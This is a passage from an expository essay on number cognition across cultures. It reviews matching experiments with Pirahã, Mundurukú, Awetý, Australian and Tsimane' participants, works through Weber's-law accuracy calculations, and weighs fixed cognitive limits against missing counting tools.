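# What number cognition across cultures shows about limits on what minds can understand

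## The question, and the number abilities all people share

Numerical cognition is the study of how people and other animals perceive, remember and reason about quantities. Some of its most disputed evidence comes from societies whose languages have few or no words for exact numbers, such as the Pirahã and the Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon. In one common experiment, a researcher lays out a row of seven objects, hides it behind a screen, and asks the participant to make a row with the same number of objects. An English-speaking adult does this easily by counting. Pirahã adults, who are expert hunters and gatherers, often put down six or eight objects.

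The errors might reflect a limit on what these adults' minds can represent, or the adults might lack a tool that other people have used since childhood and no longer notice. Philosophers have long asked whether there are concepts that a given kind of mind cannot grasp. The question is hard to study because nobody can describe a concept that nobody has. With number, researchers can study both people who make these errors and people who don't.

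### Three explanations

A *conceptual ceiling* is any bound on the concepts a mind can come to use. A *fixed limit* is a ceiling set by how the mind is built, so no teaching, notation or aid can remove it. A *missing tool* is a ceiling that exists because the mind lacks words, notation or practices it could learn. An observer who sees someone fail with a row of seven objects cannot tell which of the two caused the failure.

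The human species has no fixed limit at three or four, since most people count far past that. But it is still an open question whether people who grow up without number words become unable, as adults, to acquire *exact number*, the size of a set specified so precisely that adding or removing one item changes it.

Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, asked whether there are concepts that people cannot entertain because of the language they speak. The strongest form of the hypothesis named after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, that language determines thought, implies that there are. Gordon set aside words like "molecule" and "quark", since an English speaker who has never heard of quarks still speaks English. He treated number words as basic vocabulary, and concluded that Pirahã is a rare case of strong determinism. Even so, the limit need not be fixed. A language may lack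 a very powerful tool, and so determine what its speakers are able to think today, but they can still acquire that tool by learning another language or adding words to their own.

People may also leave a tool unused when it is available to them. In *Cultural constraints on grammar and cognition in Pirahã*, the linguist Daniel Everett (2005) attributed the absence of numbers and counting to a cultural constraint that confines talk to concrete matters within the speakers' immediate experience. Everett wrote that the Pirahã were still monolingual after more than 200 years of regular contact with Brazilians and a neighbouring people, so on this account they could have adopted number words generations ago. The cognitive scientist Edward Gibson, who has worked with Pirahã adults, takes a milder view. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Can You Count Without Number Words?*, he thinks the Pirahã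 can learn to count but have not developed a number system because numbers are of no use in their culture. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) found no evidence in Pirahã for the causal link Everett drew from culture to grammar, and they questioned some of his claims about the culture itself. Their objections do not rule out the more modest idea that people may decline a tool they have no use for.

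### What "having the concept" can mean

People who disagree over whether someone "has" exact number often have different abilities in mind. One is knowing that a single extra item breaks an exact match between two sets. If every guest has a plate, one more guest breaks the match, whether there were five guests or fifty. Another is being able to remember the exact size of a set and reproduce it once the set is out of sight. A third is understanding that every number has a next one, so numbers never run out.

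Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exact Equality and Successor Function* that two of these capacities correspond to mathematical definitions of the whole numbers. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell based their definition on exact equality, meaning that two sets have the same number when their members pair off one to one. Giuseppe Peano instead generated the numbers by repeatedly applying a successor function, which takes each number to the next. Either definition suffices, and each property logically implies the other. But a person may grasp one without the other, and Izard and colleagues propose that people acquire them independently and from different sources. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge Language and Number*, also lists succession and exact equality as separate principles. Exact equality has two parts. Adding or removing one item changes the number, while swapping one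 item for another does not. A person could know the first part and be unsure of the second.

Memory should be considered separately because some matching tasks don't require it. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked Pirahã adults to match spools of thread with balloons. When the spools stay in view, a participant can put one balloon next to each spool until no spool is left over. To match seven spools this way, she must understand that one balloon too many is wrong, but she never has to represent the number seven.

 

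Frank and colleagues separate two claims about number words. The weaker claim is that the words allow people to remember and compare exact sizes. The stronger claim, Gordon's determinism, is that they create the idea of an exact quantity. People without number words could therefore lack either this ability or the idea itself.

### Small-set tracking and the approximate number system

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons published an experiment on himself, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023) recounts. He tossed black beans into a box, guessed their number at a glance, and then counted them. In more than 1,000 trials he was always right with four beans or fewer, but often wrong with five or more.

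Psychologists attribute the good performance to *small-set tracking*, the ability to keep exact track of up to three or four items without counting. It appears before language. *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) describes an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched someone hide crackers one at a time in two buckets. The infants chose the bucket with more crackers when the choice was one against two or two against three, but they chose at random when it was one against four. The ratio cannot explain this failure, because four to one is a much easier ratio than three to two. Four crackers were more than the infants could track. Rhesus monkeys choosing between hidden apple slices did a little better, succeeding with three against four but failing with four against eight.

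For larger sets, people and many animals rely on the *approximate number system*, which estimates a set's size with an error that grows as the set gets larger. Whether they can tell two sets apart depends on the ratio between the sizes. Six-month-old infants can tell 8 dots from 16, and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12. Adults who cannot count the dots can tell apart sets in a ratio of seven to eight.

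Researchers still dispute whether these are two mechanisms or one. The neuroscientists Andreas Nieder and Florian Mormann showed between one and nine dots to 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. In 801 recordings of single neurons, Quanta Magazine reports, cells tuned to a number up to four rarely fired for neighbouring numbers, while cells tuned to larger numbers did so more often as the numbers grew. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi accepted the difference but cautioned that a single process can produce two patterns. There is no consensus that the two abilities are cleanly separate, according to *Groupitizing* (2025), and distraction can make people as imprecise with small sets as they usually are with large ones. Either way, neither ability, alone or combined with the other, gives people who do not count exact numbers above four. Izard and colleagues explain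 that estimates cannot do so because the internal magnitude for a number such as seven varies from one occasion to the next and can take any value in a continuous range. Two such magnitudes can be close but never strictly equal, and no magnitude has a unique next one.

The limit of three or four items in small-set tracking may well be fixed, since adults who count have it too. But they get around it by counting, and even without counting, people judge larger sets more precisely when the items come in groups. A fixed limit on one faculty therefore does not prove that the mind as a whole has a fixed limit.

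### Weber's law and a worked example

Under Weber's law as applied to number, the spread of a person's estimates grows in proportion to their average. Frank (2012), in *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, writes this as σ/μ = c, where μ is the mean of the estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and c is a constant called the *coefficient of variation*. Gordon divides by the true set size instead of the mean, which gives the same result when the estimates are right on average. With a coefficient of 0.15, the standard deviation is 1.5 for estimates of 10 objects and 3 for estimates of 20.

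Suppose that someone's estimates follow a normal distribution centred on the true number, and that the person rounds each one to the nearest whole number. An answer of seven then requires an estimate between 6.5 and 7.5. The standard deviation is 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, so the estimate must fall within 0.48 standard deviations of the mean, and it does so about 37% of the time. The same calculation for other sizes gives these figures:

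| Objects | Standard deviation | Exactly right | Right or off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 42% | 90% |
| 7 | 1.05 | 37% | 85% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 32% | 79% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 26% | 68% |

Someone who only estimates will thus reproduce a hidden row of seven correctly more than a third of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of counting. A run of correct answers is much stronger evidence, because the chance of getting 4, 6, 8 and 10 all right by estimation is about 2%. At the same coefficient, estimation would give the right answer for three objects only 73% of the time, far less often than Jevons did. Either a separate ability handles small sets, or estimation is much less noisy for them.

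A coefficient of 0.15 is realistic, though slightly low. Gordon obtained about that value from Pirahã participants, and it is close to the figure for college students who estimate without counting. In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous* (2020), 33 participants estimated the number of items in sets of 8 to 32. Their coefficient was 0.157 for eight items and between 0.183 and 0.200 for every larger set.

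Researchers often treat a constant coefficient as a sign that people are estimating. If people count with occasional slips, the coefficient should fall as sets get larger, because a small, steady chance of skipping each item makes the spread grow only with the square root of the set size. But the coefficient can also fall when people estimate. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reanalysed two data sets that others had cited as model cases, one from human adults and one from rats pressing a lever, and found that the coefficient fell with number in both. A falling coefficient therefore does not establish that someone counted, although a constant one is good evidence of estimation.

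### Numerals and other words for quantity

A *numeral* is a conventional word or sign that stands for an exact number and belongs to a counting sequence. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes numerals from inexact quantity words such as "few", "several" and "many", and from exact ones such as "pair" and "dozen". "Pair" means exactly two, but it isn't a numeral because nobody counts "single, pair, three". A speaker can recognise a pair at a glance, with small-set tracking alone, whereas the use of "two" depends partly on its place between "one" and "three".

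Because of this distinction, a report that a language has words for "one" and "two" does not establish that it has numerals. In the Headwaters Pano languages of the western Amazon, the word usually translated as "one" can also mean "a few", and the word for "two" comes from an expression meaning "with another body". Zariquiey and colleagues translate them as "single" and "pair" because speakers do not use them to count. In Shipibo-Konibo, a related language, the cognate words do serve as numerals. Its speakers use a decimal system and borrowed every numeral above two from Quechua.

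Grammatical marking is precise only for quantities that people can tell apart without training, as Caleb Everett (2021) observes in *The diversity of linguistic references to quantities across the world's cultures*. Some languages mark nouns, verbs or pronouns for exactly two referents, and a few mark pronouns for exactly three. Everett follows the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez in calling the shared abilities "quantical" and reserving "numerical" for exact, symbolic practices. Núñez criticises the widely held view that evolution produced a capacity specifically for number and arithmetic. Everett adds that the phrase "number sense" may give the false impression that people are born with numbers in their heads. In his view, the shared abilities are necessary for numbers, but people also need cultural practices to get from those abilities to "five" and "six".

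### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of test are relevant to the three explanations. In the table, *count range* means the highest number a person can reliably count to.

| Test | Fixed limit | Missing tool | Available but unwanted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects stay in view | Errors grow with set size, much as they do for hidden objects | Exact matches, unless words create the very idea of an exact match | As for a missing tool, if participants take the task seriously |
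| People of one society differ in counting | Errors begin near four, whatever a person's count range | Errors begin near each person's count range | The same, with count range following need or interest |
| Counting is blocked in people who have it | Little change | A return to estimation | A return to estimation |
| Counting is supplied to people who lack it | Failure, however good the teaching | Success, given enough time | Success for those who want it, but little uptake |

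If the objects stay in view, the person does not need to remember them. Accurate matching would then be evidence against any limit on understanding exact equality, but it would not show whether the person could ever remember an exact seven. Errors would be harder to interpret. Both a fixed limit and the stronger version of the missing-tool explanation predict them, and a misunderstood instruction or objects that roll about could also cause them. Participants might also not care about the task. Gordon argued against this possibility because his participants' average answers were almost identical to the targets, which one would not expect from people who did not care.

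Comparisons between distant societies have a different weakness. A Pirahã hunter and an American student differ not only in number words but also in schooling, use of money and familiarity with experiments. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi therefore studied a single population, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose adults differ in how many number words they know. If accuracy drops near the limit of each person's own count range, a limit common to the whole group cannot be the reason. Even within one society, however, schooling may vary with counting ability. And if a fixed limit sets in with age, the important difference would be between people who learned to count as children and people who first encountered numerals as adults.

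Blocking instead takes the tool away from people who have it. Frank describes experiments in which English speakers repeat speech aloud during a matching task so that they cannot count under their breath. Doing two things at once makes most tasks harder, so researchers also test people while they do something that uses no words, such as copying a clapped rhythm. If people fall back on estimating only when they are repeating speech, they need number words while they are matching. If not, the missing-tool explanation could still be true, because people might need words to learn exact number but not to use it later.

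The most direct test is to teach numerals to adults who grew up without them. If even one learns to use them exactly, that is enough to refute a fixed limit for adults in that position. A failure refutes very little, since the lessons may have been too short or badly designed, or the learners may have had no reason to continue. This is also the only one of the four tests that can distinguish a missing tool from an unwanted one, but researchers have to watch what people do after the lessons end. If someone learns to count and later stops, that doesn't show an inability, and it is some evidence that the tool was not worth keeping.

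## Matching experiments with peoples who have few number words

The Pirahã live in small villages along the Maici River and barter with outsiders without money. Caleb Everett's *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013) puts their population at about 700. Three teams of researchers have given Pirahã adults a *matching task*, in which a person lays out as many objects as the experimenter has shown. All three teams found that people estimate when they have to remember the size of a larger set. The teams got different results when the objects stayed in view, and most of the argument about what Pirahã speakers can conceive depends on that difference.

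### Gordon's experiments

Gordon did his fieldwork in two villages in the early 1990s, a decade before he published it, according to Hawks in *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology*. On his first visit, which lasted a week, the linguist Keren Everett helped him ask two speakers how many objects lay in front of them. One speaker, a man who seemed to be in his fifties, used *hoí*, which Gordon translated as "two", for two, three and four objects. He also held up fingers, but not accurately. For four objects, he showed five and then three.

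Gordon ran his main experiments during a second visit, which lasted two months. Six men and one woman took part, and four of the men supplied most of the data. In the simplest task, Gordon laid a row of batteries on his side of a stick, and the participant laid a matching row on the other side. He then made the task harder by using a cluster of nuts, a row at right angles to the participant's own, or a display that he hid after about one second. In another task, he showed the participant some nuts for eight seconds, put them in a can, and took them out one at a time, asking after each whether any were left.

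In the matching tasks, the participants were mostly right with two or three objects. Their accuracy fell with larger sets, and in the harder tasks it reached 0% for the largest ones. In the task with the nuts in the can, accuracy fell even across the smallest numbers.

Two of Gordon's results do not look like estimation. When he spaced the batteries unevenly, accuracy dropped for sets of up to six, then rose to nearly perfect for seven to ten. He thought the gaps had split the longer rows into groups of two or three, which people could match one group at a time. In the simplest task, participants were right about 75% of the time even with the largest sets, whereas estimation would give the right answer for ten objects only about a quarter of the time. They must often have done something more exact, such as pairing off the batteries one by one. The coefficient of 0.15 he reported pools this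 task with three harder ones.

His case for strong linguistic determinism depends heavily on the errors in this simplest task, because in all the others people might know the match has to be exact and still lose track of the number.

### Does Pirahã have a word for "one"?

Frank and colleagues began with the vocabulary. They put one spool of thread in front of a speaker, asked how much or how many there was, and added spools one at a time up to ten. Six adults did this. With four adults they started at ten spools and took them away one at a time. Every answer contained one of the same three words, but the range of each word depended on the direction:

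| Word | Gordon's translation | Spools when the number rose | Spools when the number fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hói* | one | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| *hoí* | two | 2 or more | 4 to 10 |
| *baágiso* | many | 3 or more | 7 to 10 |

Frank and colleagues concluded that the words are relative, like "few" or "fewer", because a word that means "one", or even "roughly one", should not cover six spools. A single spool is few when nothing came before it, and six are few to someone who has just seen ten. In *Don't Count on It*, an interview with Annette Lessmoellmann, Daniel Everett said people would describe a mother of eight as having a lot of children and a mother of one as having a small quantity. A mother doesn't need a number for her children, because she knows them by name and face.

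The conclusion is tentative because it rests on so few speakers. Frank later granted that *hói* could have two meanings, "one" and "a few", though he objected that this reading does not explain when the exact meaning would apply. If he and his colleagues are right, Pirahã is the first language documented to have no way of expressing "one". Linguists may have misclassified other languages as "one, two, many" languages, since few linguists have tested the words with decreasing quantities.

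### The same tasks in three places

For the matching tasks, Frank and colleagues tested seven men and seven women, who made up most of the adults in one village. They used familiar objects: the experimenters laid out spools of thread, and the participants answered with uninflated balloons. Before most tasks, one experimenter tested the other on sets of two and three while the participant watched. The participant then tried the same sets, and the experimenters corrected any errors.

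Caleb Everett and the linguist Keren Madora (named as Keren Everett in Gordon's paper) published a third study in 2012. They repeated three of the tasks as exactly as they could with fourteen adults from a different village, again using spools and balloons.

| Task | Gordon | Frank and colleagues | Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row in view, one-to-one | About 75% for large sets | 54 of 56 (96%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |
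| Row in view, uneven spacing | Worse up to six, then nearly perfect | 50 of 56 (89%) | Not repeated |
| Row in view, turned at right angles | Fell towards 0% | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Row hidden | Fell steadily from three objects | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Objects dropped into a can | Fell from the smallest sets | 12 of 36 (33%) | Not repeated |

The can task differed between the first two studies. Gordon's participants said whether any nuts were left in the can, while Frank and colleagues asked participants to lay out a balloon for each spool that had gone into an opaque cup. Only nine people did the balloon task.

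The turned row is informative because the spools stayed in view. They stretched away from the participant, while the balloons had to lie in a line across the table, so a balloon could no longer go next to its spool. People could have kept track of the pairs by moving a finger along the spools or by counting. Pirahã adults, who had no number words and little practice with such methods, did no better than when the row was hidden.

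Estimation alone accounts for these low scores well. *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a web page of Gibson's laboratory at MIT, gives the larger sets as 5, 7 and 10 for some participants and 6, 8 and 9 for others. Each person had four scored trials. If these were a set of four and the three larger sets, a coefficient of 0.15 predicts about 23 right answers out of 56. Both teams observed 24 for the turned row and 24 for the hidden row. For the can, where Frank and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.21, the same calculation predicts 11 out of 36, and they observed 12.

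Nobody could get 54 out of 56 by estimation. Everett and Madora recorded 32, about nine more than estimation predicts. This suggests that some of their participants paired the objects some of the time, but 32 is far too few for reliable matching.

### Why the villages differed

Frank and colleagues suspected that the equipment caused errors in Gordon's experiment, because he used batteries on an uneven surface and they may have rolled. This would also explain why errors increased with the size of the set, since a longer row has more batteries that could move. But rolling batteries cannot explain the errors that Everett and Madora found, because they used spools and balloons on a table.

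Gibson's laboratory instead blames the instructions, which may have led participants to think a rough match would do. The MIT page describes a video from Gordon's fieldwork in which, according to Daniel Everett, someone tells a participant that the experimenter wants him to go faster. Caleb Everett replies that he and Gordon both had a fluent translator, though Frank and colleagues write that Gordon worked without one. Caleb Everett also argues that the constant coefficient of variation rules out confusion. It rules out random answers, but participants who thought they only had to match approximately would also produce a constant coefficient, so it doesn't show whether the instructions were clear.

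Everett attributes the successful participants' results to earlier lessons. Frank and colleagues worked in Xagiopai, a village about 50 kilometres from the nearest highway, where two Brazilian government agencies had been active for more than a decade. Madora had lived there in the early to mid-2000s and, unknown to Frank and colleagues, had tried to teach people to count using number words she had invented. According to Globeistan's *Not as simple as 1, 2, 3*, she invented them at the request of the Pirahã and built the words for four to ten from the existing word for "hand". Madora reported that people who learned the words got better at one-to-one matching. These lessons were separate from the counting classes of 1980.

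Madora's lessons do not seem to have taught the people of Xagiopai to count, since they did no better with hidden spools than villagers who had had no lessons. Both groups got 24 of 56 right. Nor did anyone in Xagiopai use an invented number word when Frank and colleagues asked how many spools there were. The lessons may still have given people the habit of pairing objects. Frank takes seriously the possibility that contact with exact numbers helps people work out a pairing strategy even if they never adopt the words. Everett calls the lessons the most plausible explanation but says he cannot be certain of it.

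He also tried tasks closer to Pirahã life. Ten speakers watched him stomp while striking the ground with a log, as people do at all-night dances, and then had to repeat what he had done. They copied a single stomp correctly, but averaged 3.75 stomps for two and 6.5 for five. Everett saw this as further evidence of difficulty with exact quantities, but the average for two stomps suggests that the participants did not know that the number mattered. Two is well within the reach of small-set tracking, and Pirahã adults match two objects easily.

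### No idea of an exact match, or no way to remember one

A woman who puts down eight balloons for seven hidden spools may think eight is as good a match as seven, or she may know that the two numbers differ but have lost track of how many spools there were. Her answer fits both explanations, as do errors with the turned row and the can. Only the test with the row in view can distinguish them, because it doesn't require memory.

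Thirteen of the fourteen people in Xagiopai made no errors in this task. They had practised only with two and three spools, but they applied the rule to larger sets without further help. Adults whose language seems to have no word even for "one" can therefore understand that a match must be exact. They have trouble with hidden spools because they have no way to store the number. The result does not show that they can think of seven as such, and Frank and colleagues do not claim it does. No one tested whether the participants knew that swapping one spool for another leaves the number unchanged.

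The 54 successes in 56 trials are stronger evidence than the errors in the other villages, because people could hardly succeed that often by accident. If Madora's lessons were responsible for the success, a weaker form of Gordon's claim could still be true, that people need some contact with number words before they think of pairing large sets. Even then, the result would rule out a fixed limit on these adults' ability to understand an exact match, because they would have learned the idea from lessons that failed to teach them to count.

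### Subtraction among the Mundurukú

The Mundurukú have somewhat more number words. Pierre Pica, Cathy Lemer, Véronique Izard and Stanislas Dehaene reported on them in the same 2004 issue of *Science* as Gordon, and Frank reviews their results. The researchers showed adults and children between 1 and 15 dots, in random order, and asked how many there were. People almost always used the same three terms for one, two and three dots. They used a term for four nearly as consistently, though some also applied it to five or six. For five dots, 25% said something that meant "one hand", and another 35% used an expression the researchers translated as "some, not many". People used that expression for anything from 5 to 15 dots.

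Pica and colleagues then compared Mundurukú speakers with French speakers. The two groups did about equally well at picking the larger of two big sets of dots without time to count. In a subtraction task, participants saw objects go into an opaque container and some of them come out again, then had to work out how many were left. The French speakers were nearly perfect, while the Mundurukú speakers made errors that fit the pattern of estimation.

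The right answer was always zero, one or two. Mundurukú speakers have words for one and two, so they had a way to answer. They failed because they had lost track of the larger number of objects present at the start. An estimate of six objects is often off by one, so someone who sees six go in and five come out will often be unsure whether none, one or two remain.

As with the hidden row, however, participants had to remember a quantity they could not see, and having exact words for one, two and three did not help them with six. The experiment therefore supports the same conclusion about memory but does not show whether Mundurukú speakers understand an exact match.

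### Australian children who remember the layout

Two groups of Australian children seem to have managed number tests without number words. In *Numerical thought with and without words*, Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008) tested 20 children who spoke only Warlpiri, a language of the central desert, and 12 who spoke only Anindilyakwa, a language of the island of Groote Eylandt. Warlpiri distinguishes one, two and more than two. They also tested 13 English-speaking children at a school for indigenous children in Melbourne. All the children were aged four to seven.

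AP's *Researchers say numbers aren't needed to count* (2008) describes the four tests. Children shared pieces of play dough among three toy bears, reproduced a set of counters from memory, added two hidden sets of counters, and matched counters to the taps of a stick on a block. The three groups did about equally well. In the sharing test, nearly everyone could divide six or nine pieces. With seven or ten, only a few older children who did not speak English thought of cutting up the leftover piece.

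In *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*, Butterworth and Reeve examined how the children remembered the counters. An experimenter put between two and nine counters on a mat and covered them with a cloth four seconds after placing the last one. The child then had to make a mat like hers. Warlpiri- and Anindilyakwa-speaking children tended to put each counter in its original place, even though the demonstrations had shown that position did not matter. The Melbourne children rarely did this. In a later study of addition, *Using mental representations of space when words are unavailable*, Butterworth, Reeve and Reynolds (2011) found that the children without counting words were more accurate when they used space in this way.

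A child who remembers where every counter was will put down the right number without thinking of the number itself. Butterworth and Reeve compare this with a passage in which John Locke described people from Brazil who had no names for numbers above five and showed larger numbers on their own fingers and those of others present. Locke thought that names help people keep each number distinct from the next but are not needed to form the idea of a number. On this view, number words are one tool among several. A remembered layout is less versatile because it doesn't help with a series of sounds, so Butterworth told AP that the test with taps was the most striking. The children had to put out a counter for each tap, and again he found no difference between the languages.

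Gibson objected that nobody in the study came close to 100%. He argued that testing whether number words help requires a comparison group that can use the words successfully in the task, not just one that knows them. If the English-speaking children were estimating too, it is no surprise that the others kept up with them. Butterworth and Reeve's own figures for the memory test support him. Of the 13 Melbourne children, whom the tables list as four- and five-year-olds, nine averaged 0.11 right answers on the larger scattered sets and another had none.

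Butterworth and Reeve anticipated the objection that their tests were not sensitive enough, and pointed out that older children did better. Ten of the 17 six- and seven-year-olds from the two remote communities averaged 10.2 right answers in 14 trials, which is good evidence that they had an effective method. But the tables include no English speakers of that age for comparison. The linguist Felicity Meakins adds in *Counting on language and cognition* that children of five to seven in these communities had probably already encountered counting in English. Anindilyakwa also has number words, based on groups of five, that go up to twenty, and older women remembered using them to count turtle eggs. People learn these words only in adolescence, so the children in the study may not have known them.

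### A count that ends at twenty

The Awetý, a community of about 365 people in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, were thought to have number words only up to five or ten. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (2026), da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues found that the Awetý have exactly twenty. Wary Kamaiura Sabino, the second author, is a linguist and a native speaker.

The Awetý number words describe a count on the body. The word for three means something like a pair without a side, and four is "pair pair". At five one hand is complete, and for six the count crosses over to the other hand. Ten means that the hands are complete. The count then moves to the toes and ends with an expression meaning "our feet are complete". Participants often touched the objects as they counted, and looked down at their feet when they got past ten. Everyone said it was impossible to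 count beyond twenty in Awetý.

Twelve Awetý speakers did up to thirteen tasks. In one task they judged whether a display had more blue or more yellow dots, and the other twelve tasks used exact numbers from 1 to 20. Twelve Brazilian Portuguese speakers did only seven tasks, the dot task and the six in the table below. In the tasks with knocks, participants listened to a recording and laid out a wooden block for each knock they heard. The table shows average accuracy.

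| Task | Awetý speakers | Portuguese speakers | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of blocks, rising order | 96.7% | 98.8% | 0.92 |
| Row of blocks, random order | 96.3% | 98.3% | 0.59 |
| Scattered blocks | 94.6% | 97.5% | 1.53 |
| Knocks, rising order | 91.7% | 96.8% | 1.19 |
| Knocks, random order | 87.5% | 93.2% | 2.24 |
| Subtraction with pictures | 96.8% | 99.1% | 0.57 |

The Awetý speakers were clearly not estimating. Someone estimating with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 would be right about twenty knocks only 13% of the time. The speakers were also 97.3% accurate when the experimenter named a number in Awetý and they had to hand over that many blocks.

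The comparison with Portuguese speakers is less clear. The Bayes factor in the last column measures how much better a difference between the groups explains the data than no difference does. By convention, values between one third and three are inconclusive, and all six values here are in that range. The Awetý average was lower in every row. With twelve people in each group, the groups may be equally accurate or the Portuguese speakers may be slightly better.

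If people need a word for each number that they remember exactly, Awetý speakers should start to estimate at 21. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they never asked for an exact number above 20. The results of such a test would be hard to interpret, because younger Awetý increasingly speak Portuguese and could silently switch to it when they run out of Awetý number words.

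### Many differences at once

The twenty number words may not be the reason the Awetý count while the Pirahã estimate, because the two groups of participants differed in other ways too. Both peoples live in the Brazilian Amazon and make little use of money, so neither fact can explain the difference. But all the Awetý participants spoke at least two languages, and some had attended local schools that taught basic arithmetic, while the Pirahã participants were nearly all monolingual. Unlike either group, the Portuguese speakers in the Awetý study had all had formal schooling and lived in a market economy. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues cite research that links schooling to more accurate approximate comparison among the Mundurukú, so schooling may affect even abilities that need no number words.

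People also differ in how used they are to being tested. The MIT page describes a 2007 pilot experiment in which Pirahã adults had to choose between two piles of sweets, such as five and six. All four participants first asked what other goods the visitors had, and three wanted perfume. Then they asked why they couldn't have all the sweets. Each took the nearer pile. If the researchers had recorded only the choices, they might have concluded that Pirahã adults cannot tell five from six. *Numerical Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists differences in motivation, practice with tests and training in number words as possible reasons why people without counting systems distinguish close quantities less well.

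Even if a researcher could equalize schooling and test practice, number words would still go together with other habits of handling quantities. Frank points out that a society with a use for exact quantities is likely to develop number words along with ways of tallying, pairing things off and breaking large sets into smaller ones. Its members might remember seven objects by using the word "seven" or one of those other methods. Either would produce the gap between peoples who count and peoples who don't, so comparing whole peoples cannot show which is responsible.

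## Comparisons that vary counting within one society

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who live in the same society but differ in their access to counting. If two neighbours farm the same land and use the same money, but only one can count to twenty, their shared way of life cannot explain why they perform differently on a matching task. Their schooling may still differ, but researchers can avoid that problem by blocking a person's counting for a few minutes.

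### Tsimane' adults who count to different numbers

The Tsimane' are about 13,000 people who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, their language has words for numbers up to 100 and borrows larger ones from Spanish. But many Tsimane' have little use for numbers, and adults vary widely in how far they can count. Pitt and colleagues tested 30 of them. Fifteen were low-counters, whose highest count was between 6 and 20, in either Tsimane' or Spanish. The other fifteen were high-counters, who could count past 40.

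The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* describes the two pebble-matching tasks. In the parallel task, the participant's line ran beside the experimenter's, and in the orthogonal task it ran at a right angle, like the turned row in the Pirahã experiments.

High-counters started with 10 pebbles, and low-counters started with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. The experimenter added pebbles after a correct answer and took some away after a wrong one. The task ended after 20 trials, or earlier if the participant got the same number wrong three times in a row.

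High-counters made no errors in the parallel task, while low-counters were right in 70% of the trials with more than five pebbles. In the orthogonal task, high-counters became less accurate above 28 pebbles, and low-counters lost track somewhere between 7 and 11.

The low-counters' 70% is hard to compare with the 96% that Pirahã adults in Xagiopai achieved with a row in view, because the procedure kept retesting people on the set sizes they found difficult. Still, 70% is well above what estimation would produce, so the low-counters must often have paired the pebbles. But their errors show that people can know a dozen number words and still not pair objects reliably.

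Pitt and colleagues used a statistical model to find each participant's switch point, the set size at which they switch from exact answers to estimates. Suppose, for example, that a woman correctly matches 8, 9 and 10 pebbles, then puts down 12 for 11. If she were estimating with a coefficient of variation of 0.15, she would get the first three right only about 2.4% of the time. If she were counting and slipped once in twenty trials, she would get them right about 86% of the time. Her fourth answer favours estimation instead. Someone estimating 11 pebbles would answer 12 about 20% of the time, but someone counting would do so only 2.5% of the time, assuming half of all slips were one too many and half one too few. Together, the four answers suggest that she switched after 10, and more trials would make this more certain.

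The switch points fell at or below the top of each participant's count range. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, for example, someone who can count to 10 might start making mistakes at eight or nine, and someone who can count to 15 might start at 13 or 14. If low-counters with count ranges of up to 20 all lost track by 11, the gap must have been wider for some of them. These results rule out a fixed limit near four shared by the whole group.

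Most of the evidence about where exact matching ends comes from the 15 low-counters. The high-counters could count past the largest set the test could reach. If each correct answer added one pebble, a person who started at 10 and never made a mistake would reach only 29 pebbles on the twentieth trial. The high-counters' results show that people who know enough number words can match large sets, but not that their accuracy would end at the highest number they can count to.

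### Schooling, practice and general ability

People who count higher may also have had more schooling, more practice with numbers or better memories, and any of these might improve their matching. The pattern of switch points makes these explanations less likely. If a good memory independently helped people learn number words and match pebbles, the two abilities would be only loosely correlated, and some people with good memories but few number words should be able to match sets exactly beyond their count range. Pitt and colleagues found people whose exact matching stopped short of their count range, but none whose exact matching went past it.

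Two other studies of the Tsimane' suggest that the count range is not simply a measure of schooling. *Procedures and principles of number* examined whether people who can count understand the principles behind counting, such as the rule that every number has a next one. Neither age nor schooling reliably predicted this understanding, but a person's highest count did. In *Mastery of the logic of natural numbers*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) found that Tsimane' children who had mastered counting were more likely to understand exact equality, after allowing for age and education. But some children had mastered counting without understanding exact equality, and others understood it before they had mastered counting. Both studies tested understanding of principles, so they are only indirect evidence about why adults lose track of pebbles.

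Differences in motivation might also explain the results. The British Psychological Society notes that some researchers have suggested that peoples without number words do poorly because their societies are indifferent to large exact numbers. Low-counters and high-counters belong to the same society, but they may still differ in how much they care about exactness, since a person who trades often has more reason to learn numbers and be careful with them. But indifference would not explain why people are exact with seven or eight pebbles and stop being exact just before their number words run out.

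Practice is harder to rule out, because learning number words and using them to count objects usually go together. Someone who can recite numbers up to 15 but rarely counts more than 10 things might well lose track at 11. This would explain why some switch points fell below the count range, and suggests that people need a practised routine as well as the words.

Pitt and colleagues' results suggest that the participants had no way to keep exact track of sets larger than they could count in this task. That claim is narrower and better supported than the one Pitt and colleagues make, which is that the results are unambiguous evidence that language enables large exact number concepts. People might be able to use some other tool if they had one. Gibson himself told MIT that the symbols need not be words and that fingers might work.

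### Homesigners who use money but have no numerals

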